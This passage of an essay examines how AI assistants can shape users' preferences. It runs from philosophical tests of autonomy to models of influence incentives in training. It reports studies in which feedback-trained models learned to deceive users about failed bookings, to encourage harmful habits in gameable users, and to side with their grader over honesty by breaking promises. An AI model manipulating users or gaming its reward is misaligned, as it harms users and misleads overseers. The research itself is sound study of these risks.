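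Christman's own test concerns how the preference arose. In 1991 he proposed asking whether the person resisted its development, or would have resisted if she had been paying attention. He later reframed the test as whether she would feel alienated from the preference once she understood its history. If the woman read the full record of her planning session and found that the class was there because the assistant tends to put an activity in every day, she probably wouldn't mind. If she found that the cooking school had paid for the mention, she might drop the idea. Her desire could be equally strong in both cases, and she could approve of it equally until she learned about the payment.

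Whether the woman "would" approve depends on which version of her we imagine. Late at night, the actual woman might not object to anything. A perfectly informed and rational version of her would be more discerning, but might also reject things the real woman has good reason to keep. Christman discusses the same choice in moral theory, where an obligation that only an idealised self would accept is no longer literally self-imposed. A company that says its users would approve on reflection is also hard to contradict if nobody has asked them.

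The philosopher Jon Elster looked instead at the options people have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference. The fox has adjusted his wants to what he can get without realising it, unlike someone who deliberately trains herself to be content with less.

By this test, nothing is wrong with the woman's preference for the flat near the school, because the beach flat was available and she turned it down. But suppose the assistant had discarded the cheap beach flats for having too few reviews and told her she couldn't afford the beach, and she had then decided beaches were overrated. To find out whether this was sour grapes, someone could offer her one of the cheap flats. If she took it at once, she had probably been making the best of what she thought she could get. If she had learned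 something about beaches that put her off, the offer wouldn't change her mind.

Elster's test concerns people who disparage options they know about but can't have, as the fox did with the grapes, so it misses some of what assistants do. If an assistant never tells a user about the cheap flats, she has nothing to disparage, and the assistant can narrow her wishes without making her adapt to anything.

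### When the assistant helps with the reflection

All these tests rely on the woman's own thinking, but she may do some of that thinking with the assistant. Suppose she asks it whether she really wants to spend her week cooking, and it replies that the course suits her because she has always liked new experiences. If she then approves of her wish, she does so for a reason the assistant supplied.

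People take AI descriptions of their values seriously. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people saw AI-generated portraits of their values. The portraits matched their questionnaire answers only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.58. Even so, five of the 20 preferred the AI's portrait to the one based on their own answers, and 13 left convinced that AI can understand human values. One participant realised she had misread some survey questions that the AI had interpreted correctly. Help with reflection can therefore correct people's picture of themselves as well as distort it.

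An assistant could interfere with each test in a different way. It could supply the second-order desire that Frankfurt relies on. If she asks it why the class was in her plan, it also supplies the history that Christman wants her to judge. She may also depend on it to know what is possible, as Elster's test requires. Her impression of the assistant would be a poor guide to how much to correct for its influence. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's perceptions of the chatbots didn't predict whose values had shifted.

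The same difficulty affects attempts to measure the problem. When Sharma and colleagues searched conversations with Claude for distorted value judgements, they looked for shifts that users "do not endorse" or that conflict with their authentic values. They noted that some shifts are appropriate, since people refine their values through reflection and dialogue. If the assistant itself had taught a user to endorse a shift, the first criterion would miss it, and a transcript seldom contains enough evidence to apply the second.

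Critics of Frankfurt think his account leads to an infinite regress. If manipulation can taint a desire, it can also taint the person's judgement of that desire, so she would need a third judgement to check the second, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered that a "decisive" commitment ends the series. He later appealed to satisfaction, meaning that the person feels no restlessness or resistance towards her motives. This stops the regress, but it is a poor test for the influence of a pleasant, agreeable assistant, which may leave its user with no restlessness at all.

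The regress arises only if a higher judgement has to certify every judgement below it, and people don't check other things that way. Someone who doubts her bathroom scales needs only one other set that is unlikely to have the same fault. Similarly, the woman can compare her wish with a note she wrote before planning, stop using the assistant for a week and see whether she still wants the course, or talk to her sister, whose opinions also have outside causes, but different ones.

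For a single holiday, then, this is a practical difficulty. It would be much more serious if the assistant had helped write the note, her sister used the same assistant, and both had consulted it about everything for ten years. They would have few independent checks left. Philosophers also disagree about which influences count as distorting, and the woman can't settle that disagreement by reflecting further.

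### The dispute over inauthentic value shifts

Karlan uses a definition of authenticity that requires people to act on the ideals they sincerely accept at the time. He imagines Hallie, a hiring manager who is committed to treating applicants fairly. A filtering algorithm cuts more than 250 applications to 15, and she interviews six people and hires someone good. But such filters can worsen bias, so Hallie may well have acted against her commitment without knowing it.

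Hallie's values stay the same in this story. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that accounts like Karlan's don't capture what happens when values change. Suppose Hallie came to think, after years of using the filter, that a fair search is whatever the filter produces. Her actions would match her values again, and she would have no reason to object under Karlan's definition.

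Buijsman and colleagues therefore propose a further condition, that a person must at least be able to become aware of a change in her values. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her practical identity, the central commitments that shape how she sees the world and acts. An inauthentic value shift is an unnoticed change that leaves her in conflict with that identity. They consider such shifts harder to repair than lost skills, because she has to work out which of her values to trust and may find the newer ones hard to give up.

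Buijsman and colleagues "postulate" that inauthentic shifts in values build up over repeated use, but their evidence is indirect. They cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI and kept making more errors once they no longer had its help. They also cite the 2023 autocomplete study by Jakesch and colleagues, which measured opinions about social media. Neither study measured values. Rahman and colleagues did measure a shift in values, but it was short-lived. Whether assistants cause lasting shifts of this kind is still unknown, but philosophers can already ask what would be wrong with them.

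In *Inauthentic Value Shifts: More than Manipulation*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) reply to a 2025 commentary by Aboodi. According to their summary, Aboodi objects that inauthentic value shifts may be a problem when they result from manipulation but are not a separate problem, and that only Western cultures worry about authenticity and autonomy at all. The reply maintains that alienation from one's identity is itself a problem that designers have to account for.

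The first objection is easier to judge in a case without a manipulator. Suppose an assistant was trained on travel writing that recommends keeping busy. After planning trips with it for several years, the woman comes to look down on the idle holidays she used to treasure. Nobody intended this. If only manipulation matters, nothing has gone wrong, just as nothing need have gone wrong if she had changed in the same way after moving to a hectic city.

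Whether a preference is still the user's own depends largely on what counts as manipulation. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation assume a manipulative intention or attitude, which is often missing when algorithms choose what people see. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives the example of an algorithm that shows videos about insurrection, along with gun advertisements, both to people who fantasise about an uprising and to people who fear one. Some of the frightened viewers may buy a gun, although the engineer only meant to show people things that already interested them.

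Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* defines manipulation more broadly, as influence that aims at a goal through a method that wasn't chosen to reveal reasons to the other person. An assistant that describes a class in whatever words make users accept it could therefore manipulate them even if no one meant any harm. Under this definition, Aboodi's first objection amounts to conceding most of what critics of AI influence care about. But the definition doesn't cover the effect of the travel writing, because that effect was unintended.

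If the woman looked back and missed her old pleasure in doing nothing, she would have reason to regret the change, as people sometimes regret how a job has hardened them. That is reason enough for designers to care about such shifts. But it doesn't show that anyone wronged her, and Aboodi's objection is more convincing as a point about blame.

History gives the second objection some support. Christman describes Western thinkers' emphasis on individual autonomy as modern. Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* adds that European moral thought mostly concerned whom one must obey, until Kant made self-government the basis of human dignity. Even within Europe, then, the ideal belongs to a particular period, but it can still be worth keeping, just as a preference can be worth keeping whatever its origin.

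People can also object to a change in their values without caring about authenticity. Someone whose family treats holidays as time owed to grandparents might complain that an assistant had taught her to plan for herself because she had neglected a duty, not because she had been untrue to herself. Buijsman and colleagues think such conflicts are more likely outside the West because language models tend to reflect American values. Aboodi may be right that "inauthentic" is a Western word for the problem, but people elsewhere could have the problem too.

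### What designers could change

Buijsman and colleagues recommend considering the AI's role first. People do badly when their main job is to correct a system doing the same task, because they stop paying attention and get less practice. In one 2023 study they cite, consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when a language model wrote the first draft of their report. Drivers whose cars only nudged the wheel and varied the pressure of the pedal reacted as quickly as usual. In a breast cancer screening trial, a radiologist and an AI read the scans separately, and a warning from either led to further tests. This improved detection, and the radiologist kept practising the whole skill.

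The woman could decide what she wants from the trip and leave the assistant to find prices and trains. She would keep using her own judgement, and the assistant would have fewer chances to change her goal. But she would also miss ideas she might have loved.

The second proposal is to add signals that the system may be wrong. A damaged shovel, like Heidegger's loose hammer, looks and feels wrong, but an AI's bad answer can look like a good one, so the user has no prompt to stop and think. Designers could warn her when a case is unlike the examples the system learned from, and point out evidence the system doesn't use. For example, NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether patients are misusing opioids, can count painkillers bought for a pet. A note that a vet prescribed them would give the doctor an innocent explanation.

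Such warnings would help the woman avoid a town that sounds quiet only because it has so few reviews. They would do less about the cooking class, because there is no correct answer for the suggestion to get wrong. Warnings about errors help people get what they value, but don't show them that what they value has changed.

The third proposal, support for reflection, is meant to do that. Buijsman and colleagues suggest "positive friction", such as a pause that makes the user think about her values before she continues. If she notices a shift, she can decide whether to endorse it. They acknowledge that this needs more testing. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) develops the idea further, discussing warnings and "reflection machines" as sources of friction that could make users' trust more critical.

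Too many pauses would exhaust people, so Buijsman and colleagues also want systems that adapt to each user's values instead of leaving the user to adapt. This is the riskiest of their suggestions. A system can only adapt to the values it attributes to the user, and the portraits in the study of 20 people were often inaccurate. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) warn that an assistant tuned to someone's existing preferences could make it harder for her to realise that she wants something different. A detailed model of her values would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate her. The philosopher Queloz raised this objection to personalised AI advisers, and Lang (2025) responds to it in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*.

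### Freedom without an untouched self

Mediation theorists doubt that there is an authentic self for these designs to protect. In *Moralizing Technology* (2011), Verbeek argues that the technologies people live with always partly shape them, so there is no unmediated self to restore. He takes his account of freedom from Michel Foucault's late work on the ancient Greeks. Foucault described how free men tried to govern their pleasures through practices such as moderation, without giving in to them or trying to abolish them. For Verbeek, freedom likewise lies in how people relate to what influences them, and they can practise it by deciding what place a technology should have in their lives.

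The woman can't recover what she wanted before any tool influenced her, because her idea of Portugal already came from films and search results. But she can still choose to use the assistant only for timetables, ask what it left out, or let it surprise her for one day of the week.

Schiller and colleagues hold a similar view of the self. They think preferences arise through relationships with people, places and tools, so people have no fixed underlying set. They also think some of these relationships are better for people than others. Most philosophers of autonomy would accept at least part of this view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these philosophers have mostly tried to show that social ties are compatible with deciding one's own course.

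If every influence helps to make us who we are, influences are harder to condemn, and we can no longer object to an assistant just because it changed its user. But mediation theorists can still object to influences that weaken a person's ability to relate to those influences freely, such as an agent that never reports what it discarded or a companion chatbot that discourages its user from asking her friends. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* grades technologies in this way, by whether they strengthen or weaken people's capacity for deliberation, understanding and judgement.

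The woman's ability to question the assistant is a product of other tools, but the comparison doesn't require a self that no tool has shaped. Researchers could compare what she notices, questions and refuses after a year with one assistant and after a year with another. On Verbeek's account, a satisfied user who could no longer question her satisfaction would not be free. In this respect his account is stricter than Frankfurt's later one.

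Verbeek's account of freedom is more permissive about results. If the woman examines the assistant's influence carefully and then gives up quiet holidays for good, it gives no reason to object, even if her life becomes narrower. To call that a loss, we would need a view about what makes a life go well, and none of the tests discussed here provides one.

### Where the positions agree

These philosophers disagree about what a self is, but most of them could accept the same conditions for calling a preference the user's own.

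1. **She can find out about the influence.** Christman's test requires this, Buijsman and colleagues make it their basic condition, and nobody can form a relation to an influence she has no means of discovering.
2. **She can think about it with help from elsewhere.** According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, accounts like Christman's don't accept an endorsement that arises under conditions that effectively prevent reflection. An assistant that was her only source of advice could come close to creating such conditions.
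3. **She can act on her conclusion.** If she decides against the course, she can still get the quiet week without losing much money or starting again from nothing.
4. **Having looked into it, she doesn't disown the preference.** This is the only one of the four that Frankfurt's original theory needs.

Someone who, like Aboodi, objects only to manipulation could accept these conditions as safeguards, because manipulators usually rely on breaking at least one of them. The conditions don't require her to have had the idea first, or even to feel that it is hers. Leaving out that feeling matters because people's sense of ownership seems to depend partly on how much of the work they did.

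The woman's preference for the cooking course is probably her own, because she can see in the record that the assistant suggested it, she can ask her sister's opinion, and she hasn't paid a deposit. Her decision to turn down the beach flat is less clearly her own. She rejected it for being too far from the school, and she may have forgotten at that moment that she had asked for a week by the sea an hour earlier.

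## Why can training on human preferences reward changing them?

Once the woman has turned down the beach flat, an assistant that shows her flats near the cooking school fits her preferences better than one that shows her flats by the beach. Her ratings would probably go up, and a developer who trained on them would see this as progress. The developer would see the same rise if the assistant had only learned what she liked.

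Training an assistant on its users' preferences can shift those preferences by accident. The assistant changes its users a little, and retraining then adapts it to their new preferences. Training can also shift preferences because changing users earns a higher reward. Better training tends to reduce accidental shifts, but it makes an assistant more likely to find shifts that raise its reward.

### Drift without an incentive

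A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the accidental case. Suppose a scale runs from 0, for someone who likes to do nothing on holiday, to 1, for someone who wants every hour filled. A user's preference $p$ starts at 0, while the plans her assistant makes, $a$, start at 1. In each round she gets used to the plans, and $p$ moves 10% of the way towards $a$. The developer then retrains the assistant on her latest choices, which moves $a$ 30% of the way towards the new $p$:

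$$p_{n+1} = p_n + 0.1\,(a_n - p_n), \qquad a_{n+1} = a_n + 0.3\,(p_{n+1} - a_n)$$

| Round | User's preference | Assistant's plans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Each round leaves 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, of the gap, so both numbers settle at 0.1/0.37, or about 0.27. The fit ends up perfect, but about 27% of the improvement came from the user moving towards the assistant. A developer who measures only the gap can't tell how much each of them moved.

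Nothing in this model rewards the assistant for changing her. If the assistant's plans had started at 0, they would have suited her perfectly and left her as she was. Faster retraining also reduces how much she changes. She would end up at only 0.10 if each round moved the assistant all the way to her current preference, but at 0.69 if each round moved it just 5% of the way.

In the model, when many users share one assistant, they all move towards the same plans. The differences between them shrink by 10% a round until they all want the same holiday and the assistant suits everyone.

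This argument assumes that the user's movements last, which is doubtful. If she went back to 0 before each new session, retraining would eventually bring the assistant to 0 as well. Nobody checked whether the attitude shifts in the autocomplete experiments lasted, and the change in values that Rahman and colleagues measured had almost disappeared by the next task. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces covered about half of the loop, since they trained a network on people's answers but didn't retrain it on the answers of the people it had biased.

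### A model in which wants can change

To study when training rewards an AI for influencing people's preferences, Carroll and colleagues (2024) extended the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. The goal of training is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

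Their extension is the Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, in which the system's actions can also change the user's reward function:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

- $S$ contains the possible situations, such as what the woman has booked so far.
- $\Theta$ contains her possible "cognitive states". A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything about her that affects how she judges a step, including her preferences, beliefs and mood.
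- $A$ contains the assistant's possible actions, such as suggesting a class.
- $T$ gives the probability of each new situation and each new cognitive state after an action.
- $R_\theta$ scores a step as she would score it in cognitive state $\theta$.

In the model, cognitive states include beliefs and feelings as well as preferences, because current methods for learning rewards can't cleanly separate the three. If an assistant truthfully tells a woman considering a beach flat that the beach is next to a building site, she will score the flat lower. This may count as a change in her reward function, although most people would say she had learned something.

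The main example in the paper concerns Bob, whose AI system can either do nothing or show him conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original state. He scores the two actions differently in each state:

| Who is judging | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his original state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

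The system should never show Bob conspiracy theories if we judge it by his original scores, but always show them if we judge it by the scores he would give as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. We can calculate the best policy for each set of Bob's scores, but someone has to decide which set to use.

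They define influence by comparison with an inaction baseline, here for the person's whole cognitive state. A policy $\pi$ influences someone if it changes the probabilities of the paths that her cognitive state could take:

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, and $H$ is the planning horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up the reward. A training objective creates an influence incentive when every optimal policy influences the user. The toy model of holiday plans had no such incentive, because an assistant could reach a perfect fit without influencing the user.

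This definition is deliberately broad. It covers good influence, such as a tutor's, and side effects, where the change is a by-product of the system pursuing something else. Carroll and colleagues admit that the inaction baseline is hard to specify in practice, but argue that this is a reason for more caution about influence.

### Whose scores does training add up?

Developers usually write the training objective as a sum of rewards without specifying which version of the person supplies them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to specify this, three of which come closest to current practice.

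| Objective | Who scores each step | Closest practice | When it pays to influence the original Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | Recommenders that maximise engagement over many steps | From a horizon of three steps |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Training on human comparisons of finished answers | From a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Learning a reward model once, then training on long conversations | Never |

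**Real-time reward** adds up what the person thinks at each moment:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(x_0) + R_{\theta_1}(x_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(x_{H-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is what happens at step $t$, and $\theta_t$ is her cognitive state at that step.

A recommender that maximises clicks over many steps does roughly this, because each click comes from the user as she is when she clicks. For Bob, the first conspiracy video costs 100 points and every later one earns 100:

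| Steps | Total from always showing conspiracy theories | Total from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist immediately and keep him one. His original objection counts only once, because after that he no longer objects. In 2022, Carroll and a different group of colleagues trained simulated recommenders to maximise long-term engagement, and the recommenders learned a milder version of this strategy.

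The totals mean something only if both Bobs score on the same scale, and philosophers dispute whether such comparisons between a person's different selves make sense. Someone who likes this objective could reply that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, the original Bob should score it far below −100. But without a shared scale, he could always choose a score low enough to outweigh his later self's enjoyment, and his later self could answer with a higher one.

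Another example in the paper is a stronger objection to real-time reward, because the person prefers to be left alone both before and after the system influences her. Originally, she gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, she gives higher scores to both, with 25 for being left alone and 20 for further influence. Over three steps, the system can therefore earn 45 points by influencing her twice and then stopping, compared with 15 for leaving her alone throughout. Real-time reward favours making people easier to please, even if they never want this.

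**Final reward** asks the person as she is at the end to score the whole sequence:

$$U_{\text{final}} = R_{\theta_H}(x_0) + R_{\theta_H}(x_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(x_{H-1})$$

It makes sense to ask people about an experience afterwards, since they often understand it better then. But asking only afterwards gives no weight to Bob's original objection to a conspiracy video. After a single step, he scores the outcome at 100 if he has watched the video and at 10 if the system did nothing.

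Carroll and colleagues compare this to RLHF, in which raters judge finished answers. If an answer persuades a rater by flattering her, sounding authoritative or hiding a problem, she has already been persuaded when she judges it. Training then makes such answers more likely.

The paper acknowledges that the comparison is a stretch. It treats every word fragment as a separate step that might change the rater's mind, and it assumes that each answer gets its score from the state it leaves her in. But she reads both answers before choosing, so the second may undo what the first did. If a step is a whole reply, ordinary RLHF looks more like an objective with a horizon of one. The rater is also usually not the user, so the incentive to persuade raters affects users only if the same tricks work on them.

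**Initial reward** uses the person's original scores throughout:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = R_{\theta_0}(x_0) + R_{\theta_0}(x_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(x_{H-1})$$

This seems like the obvious remedy, because the system gets no credit for pleasing the person the user becomes. It would fully protect the original Bob, and it would also have served the woman's request for a quiet week by the sea, whatever she later thought of cooking.

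However, it also protects preferences that a person would be better off losing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developer learns a reward model from Charlie while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, then trains the chatbot in long simulated conversations to maximise that fixed reward. The chatbot will probably encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Likewise, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his rewards, the policy that earns the most reward is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he drifted back to his original views, the system would try to convert him again, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

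If the system keeps a user believing in conspiracy theories, retraining the reward model every few months may not change that, because as long as he believes them, he will tell the developer that he wants more of the same.

A thought experiment based on the video game *Overcooked* shows how the objectives can reward opposite behaviour. A person and a robot make onion soup together. She likes serving the soup and doesn't care about carrying onions, but she comes to enjoy whatever job she does more. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so someone who enjoys carrying onions has three enjoyable deliveries per soup instead of one. A robot that maximises real-time reward can therefore earn more by blocking the plates until she gives up, carries onions and learns to like it. If the robot maximises initial reward instead, it can earn more by keeping her away from the onions, even when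 carrying one would help the team, because she might come to enjoy it and serve less soup.

### The reluctant poet

Initial reward can keep people as they are, but it can also push them away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man called Derek whose one great ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would hate the life.

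Derek originally gives his highest scores to a life of poetry, even an unhappy one. An assistant that maximises those scores therefore encourages him to write, and he comes to wish he didn't. From then on he would score each step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses his original scores.

The situation that Derek's old self valued most also changes people, so the assistant can't bring it about without changing him, even though it gets no reward for changing his mind. A developer who checked only whether the reward function included later preferences would miss this. The same thing could have happened on a small scale if the woman's assistant had fixed on her wish for a quiet week and persuaded her to stay in a village so quiet that she never wanted to visit another quiet village.

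Derek's case isn't obviously wrong the way Bob's is. People sometimes want to do hard things they expect to dislike, and a friend who helped Derek keep writing through a bad month might be doing him a favour. But under this objective, nothing he says later can make the assistant stop.

### Why changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem

Under real-time reward, influencing Bob is worthwhile only from the third step, so a developer might train the system to look only one or two steps ahead. This removes some incentives to influence people. A system that plans over three steps also can't learn a strategy that needs ten, such as gradually making someone depend on it.

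Conversely, lengthening the horizon can make influence worthwhile. Bob's system gives up 110 points in the first step, since it earns −100 when it could have earned 10, and gains 90 in every later step. Over $H$ steps, influencing him is better by

$$90(H-1) - 110 = 90H - 200$$

which is negative at two steps and positive at three. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions, no randomness and no way back once the person has changed. If the average reward per step that is possible after the change exceeds the best average without it, by however little, then with a long enough horizon every best policy under real-time reward changes the person. The one-off cost doesn't grow, so even a tiny gain per step eventually outweighs it.

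The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be. If changing someone's preferences loses 110 points of reward and then gains a hundredth of a point per step, the horizon has to exceed 11,000 steps. People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the system, so the gain may never last long enough to make up the loss.

Short horizons have the opposite fault because they leave out later harm. In the paper's clickbait example, misleading headlines get more immediate clicks but make users lose faith in the recommendations, so they get less out of the service later. A system that optimizes only one step ahead chooses clickbait because it doesn't account for this later loss. A system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

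A developer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may give the system time to learn to form habits in users instead. Each kind of influence is rewarded over a different range of horizons, and there may be no horizon at which none of them is rewarded. Carroll and colleagues even construct an artificial case in which influence is rewarded at every odd horizon but at no even one.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation separately but aimed to maximise the time a person would spend watching in that session. Suppose a company does this repeatedly:

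1. It predicts how long people will keep watching after each possible recommendation, given how the current system behaves.
2. It recommends whatever has the highest prediction.
3. It collects new data, updates the predictions and starts again.

Carroll and colleagues point out that this is a standard way of solving a long-term planning problem. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the same policy as one that plans over the whole session, even though it considers only the next video at each step. Real predictions are less accurate, audiences change, and companies filter the results to add variety, so nobody knows how close real recommenders come to that policy.

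The same reasoning would apply to an assistant if its developer scored each reply by whether the user came back the next week, even if the developer could truthfully say that it trained the assistant on only one reply at a time.

### Models trained on user feedback

The examples of Bob and Derek prove that these objectives can reward unwanted influence, but not that training would produce it. Real training starts from a model that already behaves fairly well, and the model may never try a strategy of influence that the objective would reward.

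An early test suggests that training on human preferences can reward changing them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already received safety training. They let it hold thousands of conversations, trained it on the ratings, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

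| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
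| Politics | Asks questions that reveal strong opinions | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

Only some of this involved changing what users wanted. In the therapy and politics settings, the model mostly told people what they already wished to hear. The advice setting comes closer to changing what they wanted, because users began undecided and the model made them more likely to act. The clearest case in the study is the booking setting, where the model learned to change requests it couldn't fulfil. It sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. If the user dropped the trip, there was no failed booking to complain about.

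Honest ratings from most users don't prevent such behaviour, because a model can earn more reward by treating the users who approve of harmful answers differently from the rest. Williams and colleagues tested this in the therapy setting by making only some of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still learned to target them when the researchers removed hints in the users' background descriptions about who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

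The remedies only partly helped. Mixing in standard safety data made little difference in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to discard harmful conversations before training often reduced the problem, but in the booking setting it replaced lies with subtler attempts to discourage users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect any change. When allowed to write out its reasoning, the trained model usually justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so reading that reasoning would not have been a reliable check either.

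The users were language models too, mostly the same Llama model, and the researchers had designed their ratings to be exploitable. The researchers call the advice setting unrealistic because users who took the harmful step had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The study therefore shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how often real people give them. Real people may give them, since Claude's users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with the potential to disempower them. But some companies use ratings only to evaluate their assistants, not to train them.

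The study also couldn't test the prediction about long horizons. Its conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried horizons of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the models did not become much more harmful.

### Models that side with their grader

Williams and colleagues rewarded particular behaviour, and their models learned it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether training can teach a model something more general, to do whatever it believes will score well. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, examined four versions of OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o3. OpenAI had saved these versions at different points in a single training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

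A model that wants to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, usually behaves just like one that wants to help. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues gave the models false beliefs:

1. They made two copies of a model. They trained one copy on invented articles and memos according to which the grader rewards finishing the task, whatever it takes, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
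2. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise.
3. They compared how often each copy broke it.

If the model's beliefs about the grader made no difference, changing them should have had little effect. Putting the grader in conflict with the leadership was important because a helpful model might otherwise assume that its developers want whatever their grader rewards.

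| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and European law in turn. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader in every pairing. The balance changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users and leaders. The increase was smaller and less consistent on two of the four main tests.

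This matters for influence on users because a model that pursues a high score has an incentive to influence whoever assigns it. When the score comes from a user's thumbs-up, the model can raise it by changing what she approves of. However, applying the findings to users in this way is an inference. The grader in these experiments ran tests on code and had no preferences to change, and the researchers never gave a model the chance to alter anyone's preferences.

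The paper also lists several limitations. The evidence that the tendency grows comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short pieces of programming. Training on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. Other models do show signs of thinking about graders, though. The paper cites Anthropic, which found such signs inside Claude Opus 4.8 in around 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even though the prompts never mentioned grading.

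The study tested unfinished versions of o3 without the safety training that companies normally add before release, so their rates are weak evidence of how released assistants behave. Researchers would have to give a released assistant the same conflicting beliefs about its users and its grader, then see whether it tried to persuade people to want what the grader rewards.

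## Which preferences should an assistant serve if it changes them?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this case to ask which of a person's preferences should count when those preferences change. Alice made the first request to bind her later self, but she is an adult and may have good reasons for changing her mind.

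The case is harder if the assistant helped change Alice's mind. Suppose its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, although this would have horrified her at the start.

### Eight objectives for one customer

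Suppose the assistant handles ten dinners. Each evening it can do nothing, so that Alice gets no fast food, or it can order fast food and reassure her about her health. Reassurance relaxes her until the next evening, and without it her worries return. These invented scores show what she thinks of each action in each state:

| Who is judging | Doing nothing | Ordering and reassuring |
|---|---|---|
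| Worried Alice | +10 | −20 |
| Relaxed Alice | −10 | +20 |

Carroll and colleagues model changing preferences with the DR-MDP, in which a developer has to choose whose scores count. They compare eight ways of choosing. The last column of the next table applies if Alice is relaxed for any reason, such as an earlier mistake by the assistant.

| Objective | Whose scores count | At the start, while she is worried | If she is relaxed and asks for fast food |
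|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Alice's at each dinner | Order and reassure | Order |
| Final reward | Alice's at the end | Order and reassure | Order |
| Initial reward | Alice's at the start | Do nothing | Refuse |
| Natural-shift reward | Those she would have had without the assistant | Do nothing | Refuse |
| Constrained real-time reward | Alice's at each dinner, but the assistant may not change how she develops | Do nothing | Refuse |
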